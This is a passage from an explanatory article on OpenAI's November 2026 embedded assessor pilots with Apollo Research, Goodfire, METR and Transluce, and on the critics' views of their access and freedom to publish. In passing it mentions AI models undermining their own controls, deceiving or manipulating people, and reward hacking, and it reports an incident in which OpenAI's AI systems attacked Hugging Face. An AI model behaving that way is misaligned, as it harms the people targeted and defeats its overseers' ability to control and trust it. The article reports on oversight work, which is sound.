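To get more independent scrutiny, OpenAI turned to embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside the company. On November 16, 2026, it announced the first four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

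Two of the assessors described their tasks in some detail. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work.

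The new assessors work inside the company because some dangers arise there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The GPT-4 testers avoided part of this problem because they had early versions months before release. But their job was to test the model, while the new assessors can also examine how OpenAI tests and monitors its models.

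The assessors should also be more independent. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which would have been very useful in 2023.

Critics think the access is still too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Lama Ahmad, first author of the 2024 red-teaming paper, wrote on X that the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use. The company said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,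 welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise.

The pilots are also short. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months earlier, recommended continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

Whether assessors can publish what they find may matter most. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable, since publishing an unfixed weakness can help attackers. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, to protect trade secrets. Too much control would bring back the problem of 2023, when the public depended largely on OpenAI's own account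 of what the testers had found.

Neither GPT-Red nor the assessors provide the public register that Frase wanted or the help for institutions that Ovadya proposed. Trust and safety practitioners also have no obvious place among the assessors. None of the four organisations specialises in trust and safety, and Apollo and Transluce look for models that deceive people or escape control, not for chatbots that advise groomers. People who have run moderation systems could help to assess OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring if the company or its assessors involved them.

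OpenAI still tests for the harms that trust and safety teams know best. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* covers forbidden content and mental health and, for the first time, includes tests against safety standards written for teenagers. Writing such standards and settling their edge cases is much closer to Hunsberger's line of work than checking whether models undermine their own controls.
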